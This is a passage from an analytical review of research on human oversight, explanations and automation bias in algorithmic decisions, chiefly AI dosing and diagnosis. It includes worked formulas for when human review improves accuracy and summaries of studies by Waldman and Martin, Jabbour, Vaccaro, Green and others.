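Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), tested whether human oversight makes decisions seem more legitimate. Legitimacy here means roughly that people accept an authority's right to decide, even when they dislike the result. In the main survey, 294 Americans each read 30 short descriptions of a government computer program making a decision and rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to 100. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

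The descriptions varied the kind of decision, the source of the data, the error rate (from 10% to 50%) and what Waldman and Martin call governance: the organisation did nothing, notified citizens that a computer made the decision, or hired a professional to oversee it. Ratings averaged −26.39 when the organisation did nothing, −3.86 when it notified citizens and 8.94 when it hired an overseer. Decisions made entirely by humans averaged −8.72.

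Waldman and Martin tested whether an overseer mattered more in important decisions by comparing the effects of an overseer and a notice for each kind of decision. They had already asked 400 other people how critical each decision was to someone's life.

| Decision | Rated importance | Points gained from an overseer instead of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to repair | −8.0 | 2.34 (not significant) |
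| How to distribute school funding | 42.3 | 8.68 |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | 42.4 | 16.77 |
| Who gets parole | 66.2 | 18.98 |
| Which health services a patient receives | 66.9 | 12.72 |

An overseer helped more in important decisions, although Waldman and Martin had predicted it would help less. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that higher stakes increase the demand for human oversight. But the effect doesn't rise steadily with importance. People rated police patrols and school funding as almost equally important, yet an overseer added nearly twice as many points for patrols. It also added more for patrols than for health services, which people considered much more important. Respondents may have especially wanted a human involved where the state could stop or imprison someone.

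The study cannot show whether respondents would have preferred an explanation, because none of the descriptions included one. A notice that a computer made the decision is a very limited form of transparency, since it gives no reason for keeping a prisoner in prison. Even so, notice raised the average rating by about 22 points compared with no governance, and adding an overseer raised it by about 13 more. Some of the first gain may be a reaction to the wording, because the description with no governance stated that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight. Waldman and Martin conclude that transparency is not enough to govern these decisions, but their results support this only for notice.

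It is also unclear what respondents thought the overseer would do, because the descriptions did not specify whether she checked every decision or could reverse one. She was therefore not necessarily a human in the loop. Her presence raised legitimacy by 11.08 points in the main analysis, while each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered it by 10.80. Hiring her thus raised legitimacy about as much as reducing the error rate from 30% to 20%. Respondents may have assumed that she would prevent errors, although nothing in the descriptions showed that she did.

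Errors lowered legitimacy ratings about as much in trivial decisions as in grave ones. Each additional 10 percentage points in the error rate lowered the rating by 12.07 points for potholes and 11.06 for parole. Waldman and Martin had expected a larger penalty for the more important decisions. If respondents had multiplied the probability of an error by its severity, the risk of wrongly imprisoning someone would have lowered the rating much more than the risk of leaving a pothole unrepaired.

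### A home loan and a holiday loan

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the experiment with the eight groups. The researchers independently varied explanation, human oversight and stakes, and added a fourth factor, contestability (the ability to challenge a decision). Each of the 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had used AI to reject a loan for either a house or a holiday. Participants rated the stakes higher for the house (1.70 on a scale from −3 to 3) than for the holiday (0.38).

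In the versions with an explanation, Kim learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led the bank to approve the loan. In the versions with human oversight, a bank employee checked the decision if the system had low confidence in it. Depending on the version, Kim had no way to appeal, could appeal to the original decision-maker with new information, or could ask a different human for a new decision.

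Yurrita and colleagues measured two kinds of perceived fairness. Informational fairness covered whether Kim had received thorough, reasonable and understandable information suited to their needs. Procedural fairness covered the process, including whether it was consistent, unbiased and open to correction.

Explanations greatly increased informational fairness, and the right to appeal increased procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. None of the three effects changed detectably with the stakes. Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor for each safeguard and found that the results were about seven times as likely if the stakes made no difference to its effect as if they did.

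This is moderate evidence against both claims, at least for loans. With 267 people, the margin of error for the interaction between explanation and stakes is, by a rough calculation, about half a standard deviation in either direction. The effect of an explanation was about one standard deviation, so it could have been noticeably larger for the house than for the holiday without being detected. The range of stakes was also narrow, since losing a house purchase is worse than missing a holiday but far less serious than a fatal dose.

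The safeguards are hard to compare because they were judged on different outcomes. Telling Kim why the bank rejected the loan is almost certain to make people think Kim is better informed. Having an employee check the decision faced a harder test, because it had to improve people's view of the whole process. Participants' written comments were also more favourable to human involvement than their ratings. Seventy-five asked for more of it, including people whose version already had an employee checking decisions. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not, and still see an AI system with occasional human checks as a machine. Other participants valued a quick decision. In a further analysis, oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

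Waldman and Martin's respondents gave much more credit to a human overseer. Their overseer was responsible for the decision in general, while Kim's bank employee saw only cases the system was unsure about. Their respondents also compared 30 decisions, from potholes to parole, which would have made differences in importance obvious, whereas each participant in Yurrita and colleagues' study saw one loan. The same safeguard could also affect legitimacy and fairness differently.

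People may value the right to appeal because it combines parts of both safeguards. Someone who challenges a decision needs to know the reasons for it and needs someone to reconsider it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people subject to algorithmic decisions wanted help understanding and contesting them, and a clear account of who was responsible.

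### Why the results cannot be added up

Study 2's result for explanation and Waldman and Martin's result for human oversight measure different things. The first is a change in how important people said an explanation was, and the second is a change in how much an overseer improved their opinion of a decision. Someone could call both safeguards extremely important and still consider a computer's parole decision illegitimate. Higher stakes raised the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points on a scale four points wide, or about 21% of the range. The benefit of an overseer was 16.64 points greater for parole than for potholes on a scale 200 points wide, or about 8%. Because the measures differ, these percentages don't show that stakes increase the demand for explanation two and a half times as much as the demand for oversight.

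A cancer patient could give a different answer in every study without contradicting herself, because the questions differ. She might call an explanation of her dose extremely important, choose an opaque system because it makes fewer errors, and think it unfair if the hospital then tells her nothing. She might also accept that the hospital has the right to use the system. Averaging these answers would not produce a better estimate of her demand for explanation.

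None of these outcomes is trust, but the argument for involving a human depends on trust. Waldman and Martin treat legitimacy as distinct from trust and fairness. For example, a patient might accept a public hospital's authority to choose her treatment while doubting that it will choose well. Their results support the conclusion that people want a human more in some important decisions, but they don't show that people wanted one because they needed to trust the decision.

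The studies also vary the stakes in different ways. The vaccine example changes the severity of the illness, the comparison of potholes with parole changes the subject of the decision, and the loan example changes what Kim hoped to buy. None of them separates the severity of a wrong decision from its reversibility, which differs between a loan decision that a bank can reconsider a month later and a fatal dose given in a hospital.

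### An experiment that could decide it

A better experiment would measure both safeguards by the same outcome and make people give something up for each. Accuracy is a poor thing to ask them to give up, because each error does more harm when the stakes are higher. A patient might want an explanation more when a wrong dose could kill her, yet accept fewer extra errors to get it. Travel time would be easier to interpret. If she would travel an extra 20 minutes for an explanation when the danger is nausea and 60 minutes when it is death, her demand has tripled. Researchers could compare this with the extra time she would travel for an oncologist's approval.

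To test whether demand for each safeguard grows with the stakes, researchers should use descriptions of an AI decision that differ in the severity of the harm but not in the decision or the probability of an error. A second version could change only whether doctors can reverse the harm. Researchers should also include the right to appeal among the safeguards. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that studies should examine explanations together with people's ability to contest decisions, since an explanation may give people little say if they cannot act on it.

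The experiment would need many participants. With groups of equal size, the margin of error for an interaction (the difference between a safeguard's effect at high stakes and at low stakes) is twice as large as for the safeguard's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. If 200 people were enough to show that patients value an explanation, it could take 3,200 to show that they value it two-thirds more when the dose could kill than when it could only cause nausea.

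Participants would also need to know what the human does. Some could read only that an oncologist approves each dose, while others read that she works out the dose independently and catches nine out of ten dangerous errors. If higher stakes increased demand only for the oncologist who works independently, people would seem to want protection from errors. If demand increased equally for both, people might want a human whether or not she makes the treatment safer, or they might assume that any oncologist would catch the errors.

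## Whether human reviewers catch serious errors, and whether explanations help

Patients say they want a clinician involved, but this makes them safer only if the clinician catches dangerous mistakes without adding too many new ones. An oncologist who reviews the dosing system's recommendations can correct a wrong dose but can also change a correct dose to a wrong one.

### When review improves accuracy

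Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Without her, a share *a* of the decisions is right. With her, *a*(1 − *w*) of them stay right and another (1 − *a*)*k* become right. Review therefore changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*k* − *aw*

Suppose the dosing system is right for 95% of patients and the oncologist corrects 40% of its errors. Among 1,000 patients, 50 get a wrong recommendation and she corrects 20 of them. If she also spoils 20 of the 950 right ones, just as many patients get a wrong dose as without her review. Her review therefore helps only if *w*, the share of right recommendations she spoils, is below about 2.1%. If the system were right for only 80% of patients, she would correct 80 errors and could spoil almost 80 of the 800 right recommendations, a limit of 10%. If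 it were right for 99.9%, the limit would be about one in 2,500. The limit falls as the AI improves because the same reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right recommendations to spoil.

A reviewer can overrule an error without correcting it. If the right dose is 100 mg, the system recommends 200 mg and the oncologist orders 180 mg, she has disagreed with a wrong answer, but the patient still gets an overdose. An error counts towards *k* only if the final decision is right.

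The formula compares review with letting the AI decide alone. A hospital that would never let the AI decide alone needs to compare review with an oncologist working without AI. Suppose the oncologist is right for 90% of patients on her own. If the AI is right for 80%, and she corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 5% of its right answers, then together they are right for 84%. Her review improves on the AI by four points, but patients would do better if she worked without it.

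### Severity and the cost of review

Now let *S* be the harm a wrong decision does and *c* the cost of reviewing one decision, measured in the same units. Review is worth its cost when

*S*[(1 − *a*)*k* − *aw*] > *c*

For the 95% accurate system, an oncologist who corrects 40% of the errors and overturns 1% of the right doses raises accuracy by 1.05 percentage points. If each review takes £10 of her time, it is worth doing when a wrong decision does more than about £950 of harm. That would rule out reviewing a rash cream if the wrong one does £50 of harm, but would justify reviewing a chemotherapy dose if the wrong one does £100,000 of harm, because each review would prevent £1,050 of harm on average.

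If she overturns 3% of the right doses instead, accuracy falls by 0.85 points, and each review adds £850 of harm on top of the £10. When errors are more severe, an expensive review that prevents them can be justified, but a review that adds errors does more harm. Arguing that a human should check a decision because it is dangerous ignores whether the check would raise or lower accuracy.

So far every wrong decision has been counted as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. The system's errors might be overdoses that can kill, while the oncologist's unnecessary changes might only make one round of treatment slightly too weak. If an overdose is 20 times as harmful as a weak round, the 2.1% limit rises to about 42%. An oncologist who overturned 10% of the right doses would then still reduce total harm, despite lowering accuracy by 7.5 points. At the rural eye clinic, the reviewer's errors could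 be the more harmful ones, because wrongly cancelling a correct referral may lead to someone losing their sight, while cancelling a needless one only saves a journey.

### What an explanation could change

An explanation can affect *k*, *w* or both. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 patients and a system that is 95% accurate. Its harm column counts each weak round as 1 and each overdose as 20.

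| | Errors corrected (*k*) | Right doses overturned (*w*) | Overdoses left | Right doses spoiled | Total wrong doses | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | – | 500 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Review without an explanation | 40% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 6,285 |
| Review with an informative explanation | 50% | 1% | 250 | 95 | 345 | 5,095 |
| Review with a merely persuasive explanation | 10% | 0.2% | 450 | 19 | 469 | 9,019 |

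The informative explanation helps the oncologist tell right doses from wrong ones, while the persuasive one makes her agree with the system more often, whether it is right or wrong. The persuasive explanation leaves fewer wrong doses than review without an explanation, so it would appear successful in a trial that measured only accuracy, but it also lets through 150 more overdoses.

Raising trust is therefore different from making reliance more accurate, and a study needs to include wrong advice to tell them apart. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct diagnostic advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy.

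### Clinicians with a biased AI

Regulators had recommended explanations as a protection against AI errors before anyone had shown that they worked. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Each written case came with a chest X-ray. The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the researchers had made the AI systematically biased. Half the clinicians also got an explanation, an image that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

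| | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased AI, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. They may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not undo the damage. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly failed to use this evidence that the AI was faulty.

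Whether the AI helps these clinicians overall also depends on how often it is wrong. If these figures are taken at face value, the AI without explanations would help as long as fewer than about one case in five came from the biased version. With explanations, the limit would be about one in three, though the difference could be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a map of the regions behind it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

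### Automation bias

People usually attribute the damage from wrong advice to automation bias. Green, whose critique of oversight policies is discussed below, distinguishes two forms.

People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors among 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating after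 a correct suggestion and after a wrong one, which is enough to estimate *k* and *w*. The last column applies the formula to a system that is correct 70% of the time, as this one was in the last 40 cases.

| Radiologists | Right after a wrong suggestion (*k*) | Wrong after a right suggestion (*w*) | Change in accuracy compared with the suggestions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | −8.3 points |
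| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | −5.7 points |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | +1.3 points |

Even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions, and they roughly broke even against a system that was wrong 30% of the time. The calculation counts every wrong rating equally, although a rating one step too high is much less serious than a missed cancer. But it suggests that a hospital cannot make review safe just by requiring a radiologist's signature, because the result depends heavily on which radiologist signs.

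A doctor and an AI system can make the same mistake independently, so not every shared mistake is automation bias. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allowed for this in a study of 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the others, it ran in the background and the doctors could not see its suggestions.

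When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8% of those where they could not, so most of the matches would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%, and made consultations about 11% longer. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, which probably made the AI seem more useful than it would be in a clinic.

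### Training and warnings

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by errors in its suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group did significantly worse. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

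A second trial tested warnings about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

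A red light shows the doctor where to look but doesn't explain the AI's answer. It may have worked because it singled out the answers that most needed checking. But the abstract gives only a combined score for the six cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching errors and how much from accepting good advice. The method would also fail where all the models make the same mistake, and a green light beside a wrong dose could make the doctor less careful than no light would.

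### When language models show their reasoning

The image explanations in the *JAMA* trial highlighted the parts of an image a model had used. A language model can explain a diagnosis in words, which a doctor may find easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

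| | Single diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors. That conclusion fits the comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses, since they followed the list far too readily when its first answer was wrong. It fits less well for those who saw a single diagnosis without reasoning, because they rejected wrong advice about as often as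 those who saw the reasoning. The advantage over that group seems to have come mainly from accepting more of the right advice, and from the advice being right more often.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for that difference in accuracy. In a statistical model that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had the best results. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, they found no significant effect, though they note that this removed many of the cases where the advice could have mattered. The trial is reasonable evidence that the form of an explanation matters, but weaker evidence that explanations help radiologists catch errors.

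GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning overrode 6–9% of its correct diagnoses. By the formula, they could do worse than an 80% accurate model only if they corrected fewer than about 37% of its errors. Yet they overrode about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, so in nearly half of those cases or more, they seem to have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. An explanation may therefore lead reviewers to doubt a wrong answer without helping them find the right one.

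A language model's explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it gives a plausible argument that did not produce the answer. Such an explanation can still help a reviewer, even if it doesn't help with accountability. If it mentions fluid around the lung, a radiologist can look for the fluid on the scan, whatever led the model to its diagnosis. But for someone investigating a death a month later, the same explanation could be worthless or misleading, because it may not show why the model made that diagnosis.

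The radiologists' accuracy differed between formats, but they rated the advice about equally helpful in all of them, so asking them which explanation was most helpful would not have identified the one that worked best.

### Humans and AI compared with the better of the two

These trials disagree partly because they compare reviewers with different baselines. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used two baselines separately. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

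The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
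| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, correcting all of the AI's errors would have raised accuracy by 27 points. People raised it by 17, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the errors. In the hotel review task, they must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

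Human review has tended to reduce accuracy when the AI outperforms the reviewer. This complicates the claim that severe harm calls for a human in the loop, because a hospital is most likely to adopt a dosing system that outperforms its oncologists. The average does not show how review would perform at any particular hospital, since the results varied enormously. The experiments also measured accuracy or quality rather than harm, and a review that loses a little accuracy may still prevent the worst errors.

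In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than humans alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or AI working alone, by 0.35. This time, however, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over humans alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. They do not report that explanations helped people working with AI outperform the better of the two.

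Doctors can also lose accuracy by underusing good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected its advice, and others may not have asked it the right questions.

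### When a better AI makes people less careful

The formula treats *a* and *k* as independent, but a reviewer who expects the AI to be right may stop looking for errors. In an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that a more accurate AI led to worse decisions, because the recruiters made less effort.

A more accurate system can lead to worse final decisions if its reviewers become less alert. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital uses a system that is 80% accurate. Alert reviewers might correct 70% of its errors and overturn 2% of its right answers, for a final accuracy of 92.4%. If the supplier improves the system to 90% accuracy and the reviewers relax, they might correct only 10% of its errors and overturn no right answers, for a final accuracy of 91%.

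An oncologist who knows that a mistake could kill may stay alert for longer than a recruiter. But severe errors can also be very rare. If the dosing system recommends one dangerous dose in 1,000, an oncologist who approves 40 doses a day will see one about every 25 working days. On the other days she checks and finds nothing, so she gradually comes to think that checking isn't necessary. Trials usually make the AI wrong in a third or a half of the cases, so they may overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

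### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways people mostly cannot. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having an employee approve every output without reading it.

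Other policies let staff override the algorithm, but Green finds that people often override it in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Some of these overrides may reflect factors that the algorithm doesn't include, so they are harder to classify as errors than wrong diagnoses are, although the racial difference is much harder to defend.

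The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which reviewers understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green replies that authority alone doesn't improve decisions and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even though the explanations weren't based on how the algorithm worked.

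His second objection is that human oversight can weaken the accountability that serious harm is supposed to require. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they may approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm does harm, the blame can fall on the reviewer, who had little power over it, rather than on the agency that chose it or the company that sold it.

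Green concludes that an agency should fix or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. The formula only partly supports this. A less accurate system leaves more errors for a reviewer to correct, so review can help most in the cases where he distrusts it. His conclusion holds if staff would decide better without the algorithm, like the oncologist who was right for 90% of her patients on her own but 84% with the AI. If they would decide worse, abandoning the algorithm could do more harm than keeping it with imperfect review.

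He does not want to remove people from decisions either. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before anyone uses the system. For the dosing system, this would mean measuring how the hospital's own reviewers perform before relying on them.

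### Where review has worked

Green notes an exception to his general finding. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who used an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of its errors. Review also worked in the bird experiment, where the people were better than the AI at the task. Review by someone less accurate than the AI can work too, but only if she has information the AI lacks or can tell which of its answers are doubtful.

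Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in 2026 when people and AI divided the work, though this finding is exploratory too. In the hospital, the system could calculate the dose while the oncologist checked for factors missing from its data, such as a new over-the-counter drug or a violinist's fear of losing the feeling in her fingers. The oncologist would have less reason to redo a calculation that the system does better, and so fewer chances to make it worse.

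Human review that does more harm than good can also become useful if it covers only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose an oncologist corrects 40% of a 95% accurate system's errors and overturns 5% of its right doses. If she reviewed all 10,000 patients, she would correct 200 doses and spoil 475. Now suppose the system marks 1,000 doses as uncertain, and these include 300 of its 500 errors. If she reviewed only those, she would correct 120 doses and spoil 35. The other 200 errors would reach patients without review, so the hospital should also send her any dose large enough to kill, even if the system hasn't marked it as uncertain.

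It can be hard to tell from ordinary practice whether reviewers are catching errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who had not. This suggests the doctors were not copying, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been dangerously wrong.

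A hospital could test whether its oncologists catch serious errors by putting wrong doses into a training version of the dosing system and counting how many they correct. Waiting for real errors would take much longer. If the system recommended a dangerous dose for one patient in 1,000, the hospital would need about 100,000 patients to see 100 such errors. The test should include right doses too, since an oncologist who rejected everything would catch every error. Wrong doses should also be rare, or the oncologists will be more watchful in the test than in their normal work.

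## Whether one safeguard can replace another

If a hospital ran such a test and found that its oncologists missed most of the wrong doses and that explanations hardly helped them, it would have good reason to reconsider the suppliers' claims that an oncologist's approval can replace explanations, or that explanations can replace approval. A supplier might also say its dosing system is accurate enough to need no explanations.

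### Accuracy instead of explanation

Alex John London argues that patients may suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because people can understand it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his view that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that they benefit patients in other ways.

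Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a philosophical basis for relying on opaque systems. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable process, even if no one can explain it. One of their examples is a chemotherapy dose. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes them as saying that doctors can trust the dose because "dose-AI is a reliable medical AI system".

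Whether a system is reliable in this sense depends on how people designed, used and maintained it and on what experts know about the subject, as well as on its test scores. In an example from Buijsman, software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well in a test but would still be unreliable, because experts don't consider the shape of a face a good guide to criminality. To apply the theory, a hospital would therefore need to know what information its dosing system uses, but not how the system combined it for a particular patient.

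Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can remove opacity. Many explanations come from a second program that describes what the first one did. If the explanation is that a skin cancer system relied on a mole's size, shape and colour, people need a reason to believe it, and a third program used to check it would need checking too. This is a good argument against accepting an explanation just because it looks convincing. But researchers can test whether explanations are faithful. If a good record can justify believing an opaque system's doses, a good record in such tests can justify believing its explanations. The argument also doesn't apply to a simple formula, which needs no second program to explain it.

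An explanation may be useful even if it only approximates what the system did. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

Krishnan (2020), as summarised by Buijsman, considers three reasons for wanting explanations and thinks there is another way to meet each need. If doctors need a justification for acting on an output, the system's reliability provides one. People who want to prevent discrimination can compare the results for different groups and correct the differences. A doctor who disagrees with the system only needs to know which features it considered.

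Her answer about discrimination is the most convincing. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) discusses software that detects cancerous moles less accurately on dark skin. The software doesn't use skin colour to make its diagnosis, so explaining one patient's result would not reveal the problem, but comparing error rates across skin colours would. Her answer about disagreement is less convincing. An oncologist whose dose differs from the system's by 30% learns little from being told that the system used weight, kidney function and blood counts, because she used them too.

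A system's reliability can justify acting on some of its outputs but not others. Robbins imagines the world's best heart surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. If a nurse asked why, nobody would accept the answer that it must have been right because the best surgeon did it. The surgeon's record would be a better reason to accept her choice between two standard stitches, where nothing suggests a mistake.

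The same is true of doses. Suppose the dosing system makes ten errors in 10,000 patients. Twenty of its doses look alarmingly high, and eight of the errors are among them. The system is then right for 99.9% of patients overall but for only 60% of those with an alarming dose. An oncologist deciding whether to accept an alarming dose needs the 60% figure, not the overall one.

Durán and Jongsma call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for a doctor to act. An oncologist might be justified in believing that a dose gives the violinist the best chance of avoiding a relapse, but still be wrong to give it without asking about her fingers. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the theory's supporting arguments compelling but point out this gap between justified belief and justified action. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), their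 reply to commentators, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the data behind it. Under their theory, a hospital could therefore do without explanations but would still need competent doctors.

### When the more accurate system gives worse results

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate system benefits patients only if clinicians use it well. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if they are experts in the subject or find the algorithm opaque.

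Suppose oncologists working alone choose the right dose for 90% of patients, an opaque system for 98%, and an interpretable one for 96%. If the oncologists follow the opaque system for only half their patients, 94% get the right dose. If they follow the interpretable one for nine patients in ten, 95.4% do. The opaque system would give better results only if they followed it for more than about two-thirds of their patients. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if clinicians' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, designers may have reason to accommodate it. A hospital could also try to change the oncologists' minds by showing them the opaque system's results.

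There may be no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Hatherley and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models often match complex ones, particularly when the data have naturally meaningful features. Weight, kidney function and blood counts are such features, so a dosing system is a better candidate for a simple model than a system that analyzes photographs. Rudin would allow opaque systems in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate.

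Buijsman adds that people may use an accurate system badly even when they don't reject it outright. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with and without advice from an AI system that was 86% accurate. They were right 55.5% of the time without the advice and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their own answer in 72% of the cases where it differed from the system's.

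That can't be the whole explanation. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. If people had switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. Either they tended to switch when the AI was wrong, or the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw. People in the similar experiment from the 2024 meta-analysis did much better with AI than without it, so the hotel review experiment is weak evidence that people make poor use of good advice.

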